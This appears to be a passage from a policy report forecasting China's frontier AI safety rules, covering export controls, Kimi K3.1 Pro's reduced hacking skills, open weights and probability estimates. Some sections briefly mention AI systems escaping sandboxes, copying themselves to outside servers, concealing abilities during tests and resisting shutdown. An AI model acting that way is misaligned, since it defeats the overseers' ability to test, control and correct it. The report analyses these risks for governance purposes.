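Scholars at Zhejiang University have tried to answer some of them. They released a draft law of 99 articles on 24 September 2026, according to Red Star News, and a second version on 7 November. 杨 (2026), in *浙大发布《人工智能法》建议稿2.0版*, lists some of the problems it addresses, including who pays when an agent orders the wrong meal and whether asking an agent to make a payment gives it legal authority to act for the user. Caixin reports that the first version also responded to companies' complaints about duplicated compliance work, too many procedures before launch,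 and the burden on small businesses. An economic planning agency could support this kind of text, but these concerns have little to do with frontier risks.

None of the 2026 statements commits anyone to submitting a bill, which is the case against expecting a law soon. The 2023 plan was more definite than its successors because it named a draft law and the body that would receive it. The State Council discussed AI at a meeting on 29 June 2026, and the official report called for a graded safety supervision system that adapts as the technology changes, but didn't mention a law. China Daily's *Use of AI to expand across industries* (2026) reported the November press conference mainly as news about spreading AI through the economy.

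Expert opinion hasn't shifted in favor of passing a comprehensive law quickly either. In October, Procuratorate Daily described an early consensus among scholars that China can't expect to pass one all-embracing law in a single step. China Daily's *AI governance calls for effective legislation* (2026), which excerpts the Legal Daily interview, lists priorities for the next three to five years that include data, liability and moving the rules on algorithm registration and security assessment into higher-level legislation. The government could do all of that through separate laws and State Council regulations.

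Support for a law is broader than in 2023, but the commitment to passing one, which earlier forecasters misjudged, is no firmer. Better evidence that a law is coming would be a State Council meeting that approves a draft, or an NPC Standing Committee plan that lists the AI law for a first review instead of leaving that review to depend on circumstances. Even then, the bill would normally still need to pass through the legislature's three reviews.

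## Does a record built on content rules carry over to frontier risks?

Projecting China's AI record forward onto frontier risks takes an argument with three premises:

1. China has regulated visible AI harms with quick, provisional rules that it could revise.
2. The same agencies will regulate frontier risks with the same tools.
3. Those tools can do the same job on frontier risks as on visible harms.

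If all three premises are true, China will probably regulate frontier risks in the same way. The third premise is the weakest, and it is easy to leave out because it sounds like part of the second. The first is mostly true, and the second was already partly false by October 2026.

### Which harms got quick rules?

The six AI rules compared earlier took a median of five months from draft to final text, and several were provisional. But most of the harms they addressed were both visible and politically threatening. Zhang thinks China acted early on AI mainly because it feared losing control over public discourse. In April 2018, app stores temporarily removed the news app Toutiao over inappropriate content that its algorithm had recommended. By February 2023, two months before the CAC published its generative AI draft, officials had told Tencent and Ant Group not to offer ChatGPT on their platforms.

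A pathogen recipe doesn't threaten the Party in the way that a viral political rumour does, so officials may feel less urgency about it. But China also made rules for delivery drivers and lonely teenagers, and neither group was a serious political danger. Thorbecke (2026), in *The AI arms race has a new front*, argues that a government so attached to control has little reason to let autonomous machines operate unchecked. That is plausible for loss of control, although Thorbecke also notes that Chinese officials publicly dismiss existential threats as American fearmongering. The first premise therefore supports predicting a quick response to a frontier risk only once leaders see it as a threat to their authority or to public order.

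### Would the same agencies be in charge?

State security minister Chen Yixin's article of 13 September 2026 is the main reason to think that security bodies might take over from the CAC. Chen's ministry runs China's intelligence and secret police and reports to the Party's top political-legal body, according to Martin (2026), *China spy chief points at US AI models in cyber threat warning*. Chen listed six major risks, beginning with political rumours that hostile forces could produce cheaply and in bulk. Chen also named Anthropic's Claude Mythos and OpenAI's GPT-5.5-Cyber as signs of a "disruptive upgrade" in cyberattacks, but did not allege that anyone had used them against China.

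China Daily's *Minister calls for AI risk control system* (2026) reports that Chen wants a comprehensive system for preventing and controlling AI risks to be set up soon. He made the call in an article in the CAC's own magazine, which looks more like cooperation with the CAC than a bid to run the system. The article also strikes the usual balance, with innovation as the primary driving force and security as the baseline requirement (translated by Cowhig in *2026: PRC State Security on AI and National Security*, 2026).

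If the security ministry did take the lead, much of the evidence in the earlier sections would lose its value. The ministry could declare the subject secret and skip the public draft, and companies would probably find it harder to bargain with than the CAC. It would also likely care more about espionage and attacks on infrastructure than about a Chinese laboratory losing control of its own model.

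So far, though, the commerce ministry has gone further than the security ministry. On 16 October 2026 it and the science ministry proposed adding 40 technologies, 23 of them in AI, to China's list of prohibited and restricted exports. Token Runner's *Beijing's Turn* (2026) quotes the draft's definition of a restricted large model, which a company could export only with a licence. A model would qualify if it

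- took at least 10^26 operations to train;
- had at least 2 trillion parameters (the numbers a model learns in training); or
- ranked in the world's top ten on mainstream public evaluations at the time of export.

None of the CAC's AI rules defines a frontier model nearly this precisely. The draft would also ban exports of technology that uses AI to generate malware and restrict tools that use AI to find software vulnerabilities.

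These controls mainly keep know-how in China. A company could still offer a restricted model to foreign customers through an app, a website or a programming interface, none of which counts as exporting the model. The controls would therefore keep foreign competitors from copying the model but not foreign criminals from using it, and they would not affect use inside China. The malware clauses come closer to safety regulation. According to AsiaOne's *Beijing seeks tighter grip on AI exports amid US rivalry* (2026), the ministry wants to prevent misuse of systems that can write and modify malicious software by themselves.

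The commerce ministry followed a procedure similar to the CAC's. It published a draft, gave the public 30 days to comment, and made exporters register listed technologies from the day the draft was published, before the list was final. Quick, provisional rulemaking is evidently not peculiar to the CAC, so the first premise can hold even though the second partly fails.

### Risks that arise before release

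The CAC's tools work at public release because that is when a company needs something from the state, such as a filing number or a place in an app store. The exemption for training and internal use matters more for some risks than for others.

Someone who wants a chatbot's help making a nerve agent first needs access to the chatbot, so testing it before release is early enough. But a thief can steal a model's weights before release, and an AI agent can escape from a test environment during development. The filing system can therefore still address most misuse by the public, but the exemption keeps it from addressing much of the risk of loss of control.

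Suppose the Hangzhou company lets its research model run experiments overnight with internet access, and the model copies itself to a rented server. The Interim Measures would not require anyone to assess the model for this risk beforehand or require the company to report the incident afterwards. If the model broke into someone else's network in the process, the Cybersecurity Law might apply, but only after the fact.

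Chinese regulators have ways to reach models earlier. The ethics review rules of March 2026 already cover some research projects before they begin, though the developer's own committee usually does the review. Regulators could also monitor computing power, because, as Caputo points out, large training runs need so many scarce chips and so much energy that regulators can track which companies are attempting them. The revoked US executive order set computing thresholds for data centres as well as for models.

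Reuters reported in July 2026 that Chinese authorities had talked with Alibaba, ByteDance and Z.AI about restricting overseas access to China's most advanced models, including unreleased ones. The state could therefore extend its oversight to training and internal use. But the CAC's record is poor evidence that the state will do so, because the CAC could have regulated these activities in 2023 and exempted them instead.

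### Open weights and the Kimi K3.1 Pro case

The remedies in the Interim Measures, from correcting a model to suspending a service, depend on the provider still controlling the model. Once a developer publishes the weights, it can't recall or repair every copy, as TC260 acknowledges in Framework 3.0. The best time to prevent harm is therefore before publication, but companies have mostly decided for themselves whether to publish.

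Moonshot made that decision with Kimi K3.1 Pro, which it released in October 2026. The model got steadily better at finding and exploiting software flaws as Moonshot trained it further on top of its existing base. Maier (2026), in *Kimi K3.1 Pro*, explains that the company traced this to security material in its general training data and to security tasks in its reinforcement learning, in which a model practises tasks and is rewarded for success. Moonshot removed both and kept the general coding tasks.

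It then measured the effect with a test that gives a model the source code, the compiled program and a short hint about a recently disclosed flaw in software such as the Linux kernel. To pass, the model must get the program to run code that the model chooses within three attempts.

| Model | Tasks solved |
|---|---|
| Kimi K3, the predecessor | 33.3% |
| Kimi K3.1 Pro, as released | 81.0% |
| DeepSeek V4.1-Flash, a rival open model | 85.7% |
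| Kimi K3.1 Pro, trained without the removal | 90.5% |

The scores for K3 and V4.1-Flash come from *Moonshot releases Kimi K3.1 Pro and says it cut its hacking skills* (Constantin, 2026). Removing hacking skills doubled the share of tasks the model failed, from 9.5 to 19 percent, but erased only about a sixth of its improvement over K3. When the weights came out in early November, anyone could download a model that solved four in five of these tasks.

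Moonshot says it aims not to publish weights that "extend the absolute frontier of cyber capability" (Baptista, 2026, *Moonshot curbs hacking ability in new Kimi model as fears grow*). The company argues that K3.1 Pro meets this standard because closed models released at least three months earlier are still better at cyberattacks. It adds that open models help defenders, for example by letting organisations check old software that rarely gets a security review.

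The argument about defenders is reasonable, but the standard is a weak basis for regulation because it rises whenever a competitor releases a stronger model. It also compares raw ability and ignores the safeguards on public versions of closed models, which their owners can monitor and update. Kimi K3's safeguards did not stop it from attempting offensive cyber operations when government evaluators tested it, according to TechInformed's *open weight ai model kimi k3 completes simulated network attack*. The US standards agency NIST scored K3 at 32 percent on a different test, ExploitBench, and found it more capable than GLM-5.2, previously the strongest open-weight model in this field.

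The case also shows what could go wrong if a frontier rule required only "effective measures", as the generative AI rules do. Moonshot could argue convincingly that it had complied with such a rule, because it took a measure that had a measurable effect. A rule that set a maximum score would have stopped the release or forced Moonshot to remove much more. A duty to make an effort is sensible for a chatbot that gets dates wrong, but it may achieve very little for weights that nobody can recall once they are released.

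A threshold based on the original training run would also have missed most of the change. K3.1 Pro has the same base as K3 and differs mainly in its later training, yet its exploit score more than doubled even after the removal.

The draft export controls could provide a new but light check on open weights. They would not cover technology already public, but new open-source releases would not be exempt, and the commerce ministry lists them among the cases for automatic licensing. Kimi K3 has 2.8 trillion parameters, so a successor of the same size would probably count as a restricted model, unless the final rule counts only the parameters active at any one time. The developer MiniMax told the Hong Kong stock exchange on 23 October that it had already registered the open-source release of some of its models.

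Through registration, the state at least learns which weights are about to leave the country. Automatic licensing wouldn't stop a dangerous release, but once the procedure exists, officials could make approval less automatic.

### Does rivalry with the United States rule out strict rules?

Strict rules are more damaging when a rival is close. On Terminal-Bench 4.0, a test of coding agents, K3.1 Pro scored 65.7 percent, compared with 66.4 for Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 and 58.2 for OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra. If a safety review delayed such a model by six months, its developer could lose customers and China could fall further behind the leading American companies. Zhang argues that American chip controls have already weakened Beijing's interest in strict regulation, and competition this close would weaken it further.

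But the same figures suggest that companies can take some precautions and remain competitive. K3.1 Pro came within a point of Claude Opus 5.5 after Moonshot had removed the security data. Moonshot did not report a coding score for a version trained with that data, so we don't know how much the removal hurt performance, but the loss can't have been ruinous. Other companies are also doing safety work voluntarily. Thorbecke reports that Tencent published an 81-page report on its Hy4 model with outside evaluations of frontier risks, and that DeepSeek hired a third party to assess whether its V4 Pro system could escape human control.

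A rule that required such tests would mainly affect a few leading developers, several of which already do something similar. Rivalry is a much better argument against rules that delay or block a model than against rules that require a company to test one. It can even encourage regulation, as it did with the export controls and as Chen's warning about American models might.

### Failures that nobody sees or can repair

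Revising a rule after it fails works only if someone notices the failure and there is still time to repair the damage. Both are true when a chatbot gives the wrong date for a bridge. But the failure goes unnoticed when a model conceals its abilities during a test, and it may be too late to repair the damage once a pathogen is released.

Regulators could learn from near misses instead. Officials learned a good deal from the sandbox escapes of summer 2026, which did limited damage, and the companion rules show that China will regulate after an accident abroad. Researchers are also producing more evidence. A Shanghai laboratory tested five leading open-weight models and found that the basic components of loss of control are already appearing and can be measured. But regulators can learn from near misses only if someone reports them, and developers have usually published little. Of 857 model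 releases from 2021 to mid-September 2026, only 3.6 percent came with a safety report from the developer, according to an analysis Thorbecke cites.

The 2023 revision offers limited reassurance about frontier rules, because the CAC was responding mostly to objections and political pressure, not to failures of a rule in force. If regulators revised a frontier rule the same way, companies could show what a test costs them, but nobody could point to an attack it prevented, so revisions would tend to loosen the rule until something went visibly wrong.

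### What China did after the gene-edited babies

China had such a shock in another field in late November 2018, when the scientist He Jiankui announced that twin girls had been born from embryos whose genes he had edited to try to make them resistant to HIV.

Since 2003, the technical norms of China's health ministry for assisted reproduction had prohibited doctors from altering the genes of human embryos for reproduction, and ethical guidelines from the same year had prohibited researchers from implanting embryos used in research. But neither document made violations a crime, and ethics committees in hospitals and universities did much of the everyday oversight. Investigators later concluded that He Jiankui had forged the ethics approval.

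| Date | Response | Time since the announcement |
|---|---|---|
| February 2019 | The health commission publishes a draft regulation on new biomedical technologies | 3 months |
| December 2019 | A Shenzhen court sentences He to three years in prison and a fine of 3 million yuan | 13 months |
| May 2020 | The new Civil Code requires research on human genes and embryos to respect health, ethics and the public interest | 18 months |
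| October 2020 | The Biosecurity Law requires approval or filing for medium- and high-risk biotechnology research | 23 months |
| December 2020 | A criminal law amendment makes implanting gene-edited embryos a crime, with up to seven years in prison | 25 months |
| September 2025 | The State Council issues the final regulation on new biomedical technologies | 6 years and 10 months |

The court convicted He of practising medicine illegally because the law had no more specific crime to charge. The legislature added one within about two years, as part of a larger package of criminal amendments. The detailed regulation was the first text to appear but the last to be finished, and it took effect only in May 2026.

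If an AI accident led to a similar response, officials would first punish someone under existing law, and the legislature would add broad duties and perhaps a new criminal offence within two or three years. A working system of licences and inspections could take much longer. A quick draft after an accident would therefore be poor evidence that detailed oversight was near.

The Biosecurity Law also shows that China is willing to control research before there is any product, which the Interim Measures do not do. But the gene-editing scandal only partly explains the law, because the Covid-19 pandemic began while the legislature was considering the bill and made biosecurity far more urgent.

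In other ways, gene editing was an easier subject for lawmakers. The scandal had one obvious culprit, scientists in China and abroad condemned him, and no large industry depended on editing embryos. An AI accident might involve one of the country's most valuable technology companies, and several ministries might want to protect it. Regulators could, however, build on the existing filing system and the possible safeguards that TC260 has spent years describing. They could add an emergency test to filing within weeks, but a rule covering training or open weights would need new powers, and the ministries would first have to agree on who should hold them.

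## What frontier safety rules is China likely to adopt, and when?

China will probably have official tests for frontier risks by the end of 2029, most likely added to the standards and filing system it already uses for chatbots. Binding limits on training, internal use or open weights are less likely by then. A serious accident could bring all of these forward.

The probabilities in this section are this report's own estimates. Each starts with a base rate from past rules, adjusted up or down for evidence the base rate leaves out. These adjustments are judgement calls, so the estimates are ranges.

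### From a published draft to a final rule

Laplace's rule of succession estimates from a short record how likely something is to happen again. If it has happened s times in n attempts, the estimated chance that it happens next time is (s + 1)/(n + 2). The formula adds one imaginary success and one imaginary failure to the record, so a short unbroken run doesn't produce an estimate of 100 percent. If five of five drafts had become final rules, the estimated chance of the next draft becoming one would be (5 + 1)/(5 + 2), or about 86 percent.

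All six of the AI rules compared earlier were finalized, which gives (6 + 1)/(6 + 2), or 87.5 percent. Including the slower rules on facial recognition and network data makes it eight of eight, or 90 percent. The CAC's draft on digital virtual humans was still out for comment in April 2026. Adding it to the original six as a failure lowers the result to 7/9, or 78 percent. Even that may be too high, since abandoned drafts are easy to miss.

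A deadline lowers the figure further, because the six rules took between 90 and 301 days to go from draft to final text. A draft published on 1 March 2027 would have 305 days left in the year, longer than any of the six took. One published on 1 July would have 183 days, enough for four of the six, and one published on 1 September would have 121, enough for two.

None of this helps predict whether a draft will appear, because the count starts when an agency publishes a text and leaves out rules that officials had already considered and rejected. The chance of a final rule is the chance of a draft multiplied by the chance that the draft is finished, and almost all the uncertainty is in the first number. With a completion rate of 87.5 percent, a final rule on biological misuse has about a 9 percent chance if the chance of a draft is 10 percent, and about a 53 percent chance if it is 60 percent.

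If something has not happened in n attempts, the same reasoning gives a chance of k/(n + 1 + k) that it will happen at least once in the next k. None of the six AI rules requires developers to test for biological misuse or loss of control. Regulators finished those six in a little over five years, so we might expect about one more by the end of 2027 and perhaps four by the end of 2029. If so, the chance that at least one new rule requires such testing is 1/8, or 13 percent, by the end of 2027 and 4/11, or 36 percent, by the end of 2029.

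### Nine questions with deadlines

Each question below resolves on 31 December of the year shown.

| Question | Starting rate, 2027 / 2029 | Estimate, 2027 | Estimate, 2029 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Has the legislature published a draft AI law? | 17% / 38% | 20–35% | 50–70% |
| Does a binding rule require developers to test for or prevent biological misuse or loss of control, by name? | 13% / 36% | 10–20% | 35–55% |
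| Has TC260 or a standards authority issued frontier-risk tests with pass marks? | 17% / 38% | 20–35% | 55–75% |
| Is such a test part of a mandatory (GB) standard? | No useful rate | 1–4% | 8–18% |
| Must developers assess frontier risks before using a model internally? | 13% / 36% | 2–6% | 10–25% |
| Does any binding rule single out advanced models by compute, size or capability? | 88% / 88% | 70–85% | 80–92% |
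| Does such a threshold trigger safety duties inside China? | 13% / 36% | 4–10% | 20–35% |
| Can officials refuse the release of open weights because of what the model can do? | 13% / 36% | 3–8% | 12–28% |
| Must developers report AI incidents other than illegal content and ordinary network breaches? | 13% / 36% | 10–20% | 35–55% |

The outcomes would tend to be correlated, since one bad accident could lead China to adopt several of these rules within a year. Multiplying the probabilities in the rows would therefore give much too low a chance of China adopting a whole package of rules.

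The example forecast at the start of this report was that, by the end of 2028, the CAC and another ministry will require developers to test models for help with biological weapons before public release. The chance of any binding frontier rule by then is about 30 percent, between the estimates for 2027 and 2029. If half of such rules would name biological weapons, and three-quarters of those would be issued jointly by the CAC and another ministry and apply before release, the forecast has about an 11 percent chance of coming true (0.30 × 0.5 × 0.75).

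### The AI law

The State Council first planned to submit a draft AI law in 2023, and four legislative years have ended, or nearly ended, without one. That record gives a probability of 1/6 for the next year and 3/8 for the next three years. The estimates are higher than that because three central bodies called for comprehensive or basic legislation in 2026, but not much higher, because earlier forecasters mistakenly treated such plans as schedules.

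If the NPC Standing Committee's 2027 plan schedules a first review of the AI law for that year, the chance of a published draft by the end of 2027 would rise to perhaps 70 percent. If the plan again makes review dependent on circumstances, the chance would fall to about 15 percent.

A draft law might still do little about frontier risks, which get much less attention in the latest scholars' draft than in the first two. An official draft would have about an even chance of including a specific safety duty for the most capable models.

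### A binding rule on loss of control or biological misuse

China's first binding duty on loss of control would most likely come in a rule on AI agents. According to survey data cited by Xinhua, the share of Chinese companies using agents rose from 17.3 percent at the end of 2024 to 40.3 percent in the first half of 2026. Xinhua also lists runaway behaviour among the risks now holding back wider use, so officials who want to promote agents also have a commercial reason to make them controllable.

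China has already taken several policy steps on agents. The guidelines of May 2026 set out 19 typical uses, and the standards authorities have since published seven national standards on how agents connect to each other. On 6 November the industry ministry issued a notice on phones, tablets and wearable devices with pre-installed agents. According to Xinhua, it calls for risk assessments and better testing before such devices get access to the telecoms network. It also requires a written plan and an expert assessment before upgrades are sent to devices already in use. The filing system for chatbots has no comparable check on updates.

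That notice deals with permissions, data and users' rights, so it doesn't count as a frontier rule. But it gives the industry ministry a checkpoint separate from the CAC's. If the ministry's detailed tests cover whether an agent obeys a command to stop, the estimate for a binding rule on loss of control should rise by about ten points.

The Chinese word for loss of control covers several kinds of failure, so the question should resolve as yes only if the rule deals with systems that people can't direct, correct or stop. A rule that only requires an emergency button on warehouse robots wouldn't count.

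A rule on biological misuse would be harder to adopt, because there is no popular product to regulate and officials have published much less about the risk. If the CAC or the health authorities published even a recommended test for it, a binding rule would become considerably more likely.

### Tests and standards

None of the four versions of TC260's testing document, from the draft of October 2023 to the national standard of April 2025, includes a frontier-risk test. Laplace's rule of succession therefore gives a 1/6 chance that the next version will include one, and a 3/8 chance that at least one of the next three will. Three is a reasonable guess at how many versions might appear by the end of 2029.

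Several developments suggest a higher figure. TC260 has planned frontier-risk standards since January 2025, and a CAC official has publicly complained about gaps in routine testing. Industry groups may do some of the early work. Tang Ning of the China Cybersecurity Industry Alliance told CNR that such groups could bring users and security companies together to write association standards, and even industry or national ones.

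However, current official work focuses on other risks. *China works on AI safety benchmark as regulators target large model risks* (Chen, 2026) reports that the authorities have begun building a safety benchmark for large models, with data leaks and hallucinations among the concerns. The benchmark could later include a test of whether a model helps with hacking, but working on it could also take up the time of the people who would have written that test.

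The timing is easier to estimate. TC260 took about four months to turn its first draft on generative AI into a usable technical document, and the national standard followed 14 months later. If a draft with frontier tests appeared by the summer of 2027, companies could be using the final technical document by the end of that year.

A mandatory standard is much less likely. The labelling standard is mandatory, but it covers how companies mark pictures and doesn't test what a model can do. Regulators gain little by making a frontier standard mandatory, because frontier tests go out of date quickly and regulators can already use filing to get companies to follow a recommended standard.

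### Thresholds and open weights

China may soon have a binding definition of an advanced model, though it would be in trade law. The draft export controls of October 2026 use training compute, parameter count and public rankings to decide which models need a licence. DIGITIMES's *China's proposed AI export controls target top-ranked foundation models, advanced agents* (2026) notes that companies expanding abroad could face more clearly defined restrictions.

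The starting rate of 88 percent comes from rules that other agencies wrote, so it may not suit the commerce ministry. But the ministry's spokesperson said it had consulted research institutions, industry bodies and major companies before publishing the draft, which makes strong opposition from industry less likely. The ministry also promised to adjust the list as technology changes and to remove technologies that are no longer advanced. The numbers may therefore change, but some threshold will probably remain. The most likely reason for Beijing to shelve the draft is a trade deal with Washington.

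Export controls are different from a threshold that triggers safety duties at home. The commerce ministry's spokesperson gave safety as a reason for the controls, telling Xinhua that they would help keep AI under human control. But some of the proposed bans are plainly meant to protect secrets. Global Times' *China adds 40 technologies in AI, biomedicine and PV for export controls* (2026) reports that one would cover core technology from models trained on sensitive national data, and another would cover agents that serve defence and core government work.

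The interim registration is also a poor safety check. The official notice, 商务部 (2026), lists the main information that exporters must supply: the exporter and recipient, the destination, the technology and its use, and the expected value of the deal. The list doesn't include test results. Requiring a named recipient also suits a licensing contract much better than a file that anyone can download.

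The ministry promised automatic licences for open weights, which companies would get almost as soon as they applied. The Straits Times' *No, China isn’t killing its open AI (yet)* (2026) argues that Beijing is making clear that it can cut off the supply of open models but isn't doing so now. That seems right, and it is why the estimate for 2029 is several times the one for 2027.

The government also has a lot to lose from strict limits. According to the news site Phoenix, a study by MIT and Hugging Face found that Chinese open models took 17.1 percent of worldwide downloads over the past year, passing the American share of 15.8 percent for the first time. At the November press conference, the NDRC's Wang Ruomeng said China would keep encouraging open development. The estimate would rise sharply if the final export list dropped automatic licensing for some models, or if someone used a Chinese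 open model in a major attack inside China.

### Internal use and incident reporting

Of the rules in the table, only a mandatory standard has weaker support than a duty before internal use. The ethics review rules cover some projects before there is a product, but they don't require tests for frontier risks. Companies would also resist a rule that slowed their researchers down. Wang's promise of safety standards for the whole life of AI systems is the best reason to put the 2029 estimate above 10 percent. A published draft of those standards with a chapter on training would justify doubling that estimate.

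China is more likely to require incident reporting. Companies would have to do little until something went wrong, and regulators would get information they currently lack. Phoenix's report on the press conference says that developers and operators should actively disclose safety risks, incidents and vulnerabilities. TC260's emergency guidelines for generative AI already sort incidents into ten categories and four levels of severity, which a binding rule could use to set what companies must report.

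The companion chatbot rules are the main counterevidence, since the CAC removed from the draft a duty to tell the authorities about major safety risks. It would help to know why, because a rule with four defined levels would address the problem if companies had objected that "major safety risk" was too vague, but not if officials simply didn't want the reports.

### Should Beijing require frontier safety policies?

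*Frontier Safety Policies for AI Emergency Preparedness in China* (Zhang, Kodama et al., 2026) contains the most detailed proposal for a Chinese frontier rule. In a frontier safety policy, a developer commits to take particular precautions if its models become dangerous in particular ways. Anthropic published the first one in September 2023, and twelve companies had one by December 2025.

The proposal would make two changes to the filing process. A developer would have to keep a frontier safety policy among its filing documents, listing several danger thresholds that its current model hasn't reached and the safeguards it would add at each. The safety assessment would add tests for catastrophic risks to its existing questions about political content and discrimination. Regulators could borrow tests from Shanghai AI Laboratory, which published a risk framework with Concordia AI in July 2025.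 That framework has "yellow lines", where a developer should add protection, and "red lines", where it may have to stop development or release.

Suppose the Hangzhou company promises in its policy to limit a model to vetted customers once the model solves half of a set of hacking tasks, and not to publish the weights if it solves 80 percent. If the company's next model scored 81 percent, as Kimi K3.1 Pro did, the company would have to keep the weights private because of a promise it made before anyone knew how good the model was or how much a release might earn.

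#### The powers it relies on

Zhang and colleagues think Beijing could do this largely with powers it already has. The most important are the Interim Measures and GB/T 45654-2025, the basis of the filing system.

They also cite two texts on emergencies. The Emergency Response Law divides emergencies into four phases, starting with prevention and early warning. The National Emergency Response Plan of February 2025 puts AI security incidents on the same monitoring list as earthquakes and infectious diseases. Both give officials a good argument for acting, but neither requires developers to test anything.

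#### Its weaknesses

The paper acknowledges that safety policies work best against dangers that people can foresee and measure, and that they depend on good tests, sensible thresholds and companies that keep their commitments. Companies may underreport if they audit themselves, and a government that takes over may impose rigid requirements.

The choice of thresholds looks like the biggest of these. The paper does not specify whether developers or regulators would set them. If the Hangzhou company can choose, it may set the second threshold at 95 percent and publish the weights anyway. A company can easily write a rule it won't break. Moonshot's standard for open weights, for example, moves whenever a competitor releases something stronger.

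The proposal also has the same gaps as filing. A safety policy could contain promises about internal use, but the CAC would have little power to enforce them. A company that publishes weights without running a public service in China could argue that it doesn't need to file.

Companies' record so far gives little reason to think they would do this well voluntarily. Three Chinese developers, MiniMax, Zhipu (now Z.AI) and 01.AI, promised at the Seoul AI summit in May 2024 to publish safety frameworks. According to Zhang and colleagues, none of the three had done so, nor had several foreign signatories. They also cite a Concordia AI survey in which only three of 13 Chinese developers had published results of risk evaluations. In February 2026 Anthropic dropped its own commitment to pause development if its safety measures were inadequate. Zhang and colleagues reasonably treat this as a reason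 to make such policies binding, but a binding rule would have the same weakness if companies could rewrite their policies at will.

The chance that Beijing will require such policies is perhaps 5 to 10 percent by the end of 2027 and 20 to 30 percent by the end of 2029. Beijing is more likely to require tests than policies, because regulators already know how to check a score.

### The likeliest sequence

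The most probable path runs from a framework to a standard, then to filing requirements, a departmental rule and finally duties in a national law. Framework 3.0 already describes the dangers. TC260 would set tests for some of them in a standard in 2027 or 2028, probably starting with cyberattacks, where good tests exist and the security ministry is worried. The CAC would then expect the results in filing applications, perhaps before the national standard was final, as it did with the technical document of February 2024. A departmental rule might follow in 2028 or 2029, when ministries had some experience of what the tests cost.

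For the Hangzhou company, this would first mean a longer filing application. Its staff would test the public chatbot on a few hundred hacking and biology questions and attach the scores. Nothing would change for its research model unless the later departmental rule covered internal use.

A binding rule could easily come before the standard. With generative AI, the departmental rule came first and the tests followed. With companion chatbots, the CAC went from an entry in a framework to a binding rule in about seven months and left the supporting standard for later. Regulation of frontier risks is more likely to start with a standard, because the CAC can add one to the existing filing system and the ministries don't have to settle who is in charge before TC260 writes a test.

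This path has about a 50 percent chance of reaching the filing stage by the end of 2029.

### Sudden tightening after an incident

China has already been through a smaller version of this. The open-source agent OpenClaw spread quickly through Chinese companies and local governments in early 2026. In February the industry ministry warned through its vulnerability database that a misled or badly configured agent could act without authorisation. In March the national computer emergency response centre warned that OpenClaw could misunderstand an instruction and delete emails or important production data. Central regulators quickly restricted its use at state-owned enterprises and government agencies, according to Zhang and colleagues.

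Officials did this within weeks and without a new departmental rule, because the state can tell its own offices what software to use. They also kept promoting agents. The guidelines with the 19 recommended uses came out two months later, and in November Xinhua was still crediting OpenClaw with starting the year's boom. A forecaster who considered only the March restrictions would have badly misjudged the direction of policy.

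A worse incident would probably bring a similar first response on a larger scale. Within days, officials could order state bodies to stop using a model and tell app stores to remove it. An emergency filing test could follow within weeks, and a draft rule within months, as happened after the gene-editing scandal.

The sandbox escapes of summer 2026 had not led to a binding rule by early December, although TC260 described such behaviour in Framework 3.0. An incident would probably have to cause deaths, serious damage to infrastructure or an obvious public panic to have that effect, and one in China would matter more than one abroad. There is perhaps a 25 percent chance of such an incident by the end of 2029 and, if one happens, a 60 percent chance that Beijing would respond with binding frontier rules before that date, which gives this scenario a 15 percent chance. The 25 percent estimate has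 the weakest support of any number in this section, since nothing in China's regulatory record helps to estimate it.

### Prolonged voluntary guidance

The remaining 35 percent is the probability that TC260 keeps publishing frameworks, companies keep signing pledges, and no one has to pass a frontier-risk test. The think tank CAICT and its partners provided new evidence for this outcome on 4 November 2026, when they released a self-discipline pact on agents. 快科技's *国内头部20家单位联手！《智能体发展自律公约》正式发布* (2026) reports that 20 organisations drafted the pact, including Tencent, Alibaba, Huawei and Baidu.

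Of the pact's eight commitments, one is to improve agents' security and others cover trust, governance and users' rights. The rest are about connecting agents and spreading their use. The signatories promised to accept supervision by industry bodies and the public, but didn't mention regulators. The announcement names 17 companies, not including DeepSeek, Moonshot or Z.AI, but the full list is slightly longer.

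The NDRC's plans also fit this scenario. Wang promised transition periods and guidance to ease the burden on AI companies, along with regulatory sandboxes, where companies can try new products under looser supervision. The scenario could happen without anyone deciding against frontier rules, if the tests stayed in draft while officials waited for the technology to stabilize.

We can also check the table against the three scenarios. Suppose a binding frontier rule exists by the end of 2029 in 65 percent of futures that follow the gradual path, 80 percent of those with sudden tightening, and none with prolonged guidance. The second figure is below 100 percent because some emergency rules might not name either risk. Weighting these figures by the scenarios' probabilities gives 0.50 × 0.65 + 0.15 × 0.80, or about 45 percent, which is in the middle of the range given above.

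### Early signs to watch

Some developments should change these estimates well before any of the deadlines:

- TC260 publishes a draft that adds biological, chemical or cyber tests to the 31 listed risks, with pass marks. This would be the best single sign of the gradual path, and would put the chance of final tests by 2029 at around 85 percent.
- Lawyers who handle filings report that officials have started asking for frontier-risk results. This could happen months before any published text mentions it.
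- The CAC's public lists begin to record major updates to models that have already filed.
- The commerce ministry finalises its export list. The treatment of open weights matters more than the exact compute figure.
- The CAC turns the agent guidelines into a departmental rule, especially if the security or science ministry signs it.
- A Chinese developer publicly reports that its own model escaped a test or resisted shutdown, and officials respond without punishing it for the disclosure.

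If TC260 keeps to its annual schedule, it will publish Framework 4.0 in September 2027. If that framework describes still more alarming AI behaviour, and TC260 hasn't published a single draft test by then, prolonged guidance should replace the gradual path as the most likely outcome.

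## What does the forecast mean for international coordination?

The forecast suggests that China is more likely to agree with other governments to share information and compare tests than to limit what developers may build, because it puts tests and standards well ahead of binding limits. The 2026 talks between China and the United States are consistent with this. The two governments agreed to a dialogue and an incident channel, and nothing either has published about them restricts developers.

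### The dialogue and the incident channel

The Chinese and US governments held their first official talks on AI in Geneva in May 2024. That November in Lima, Xi Jinping and President Biden affirmed that humans should control any decision to use nuclear weapons. When President Trump visited China in May 2026, he and Xi agreed to resume government-level talks on AI, according to Xinhua's *China, U.S. agree on intergovernmental dialogue on AI* (2026). *中美AI “拐点”？* (2026), a report by the Chinese state broadcaster CCTV, recounts the Geneva talks and the Lima statement and calls the Washington summit of September 2026 an important breakthrough.

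The official Chinese list of summit results, in Xinhua's *China and the United States reach eight deliverables and understandings* (2026), contains two commitments on AI: a dialogue on risks and benefits, and "a bilateral communication channel for AI incidents". The American fact sheet contains the same two. ChinaTechNews.com's *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) quotes both texts. The Chinese text schedules the next exchange "in November", the American one "by November". The White House wrote "super intelligence", Trump's preferred name for AI. Berkowitz (2026), in *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*, reports the White House's claim that both sides had agreed to use the term, but the Chinese list uses "AI" throughout.

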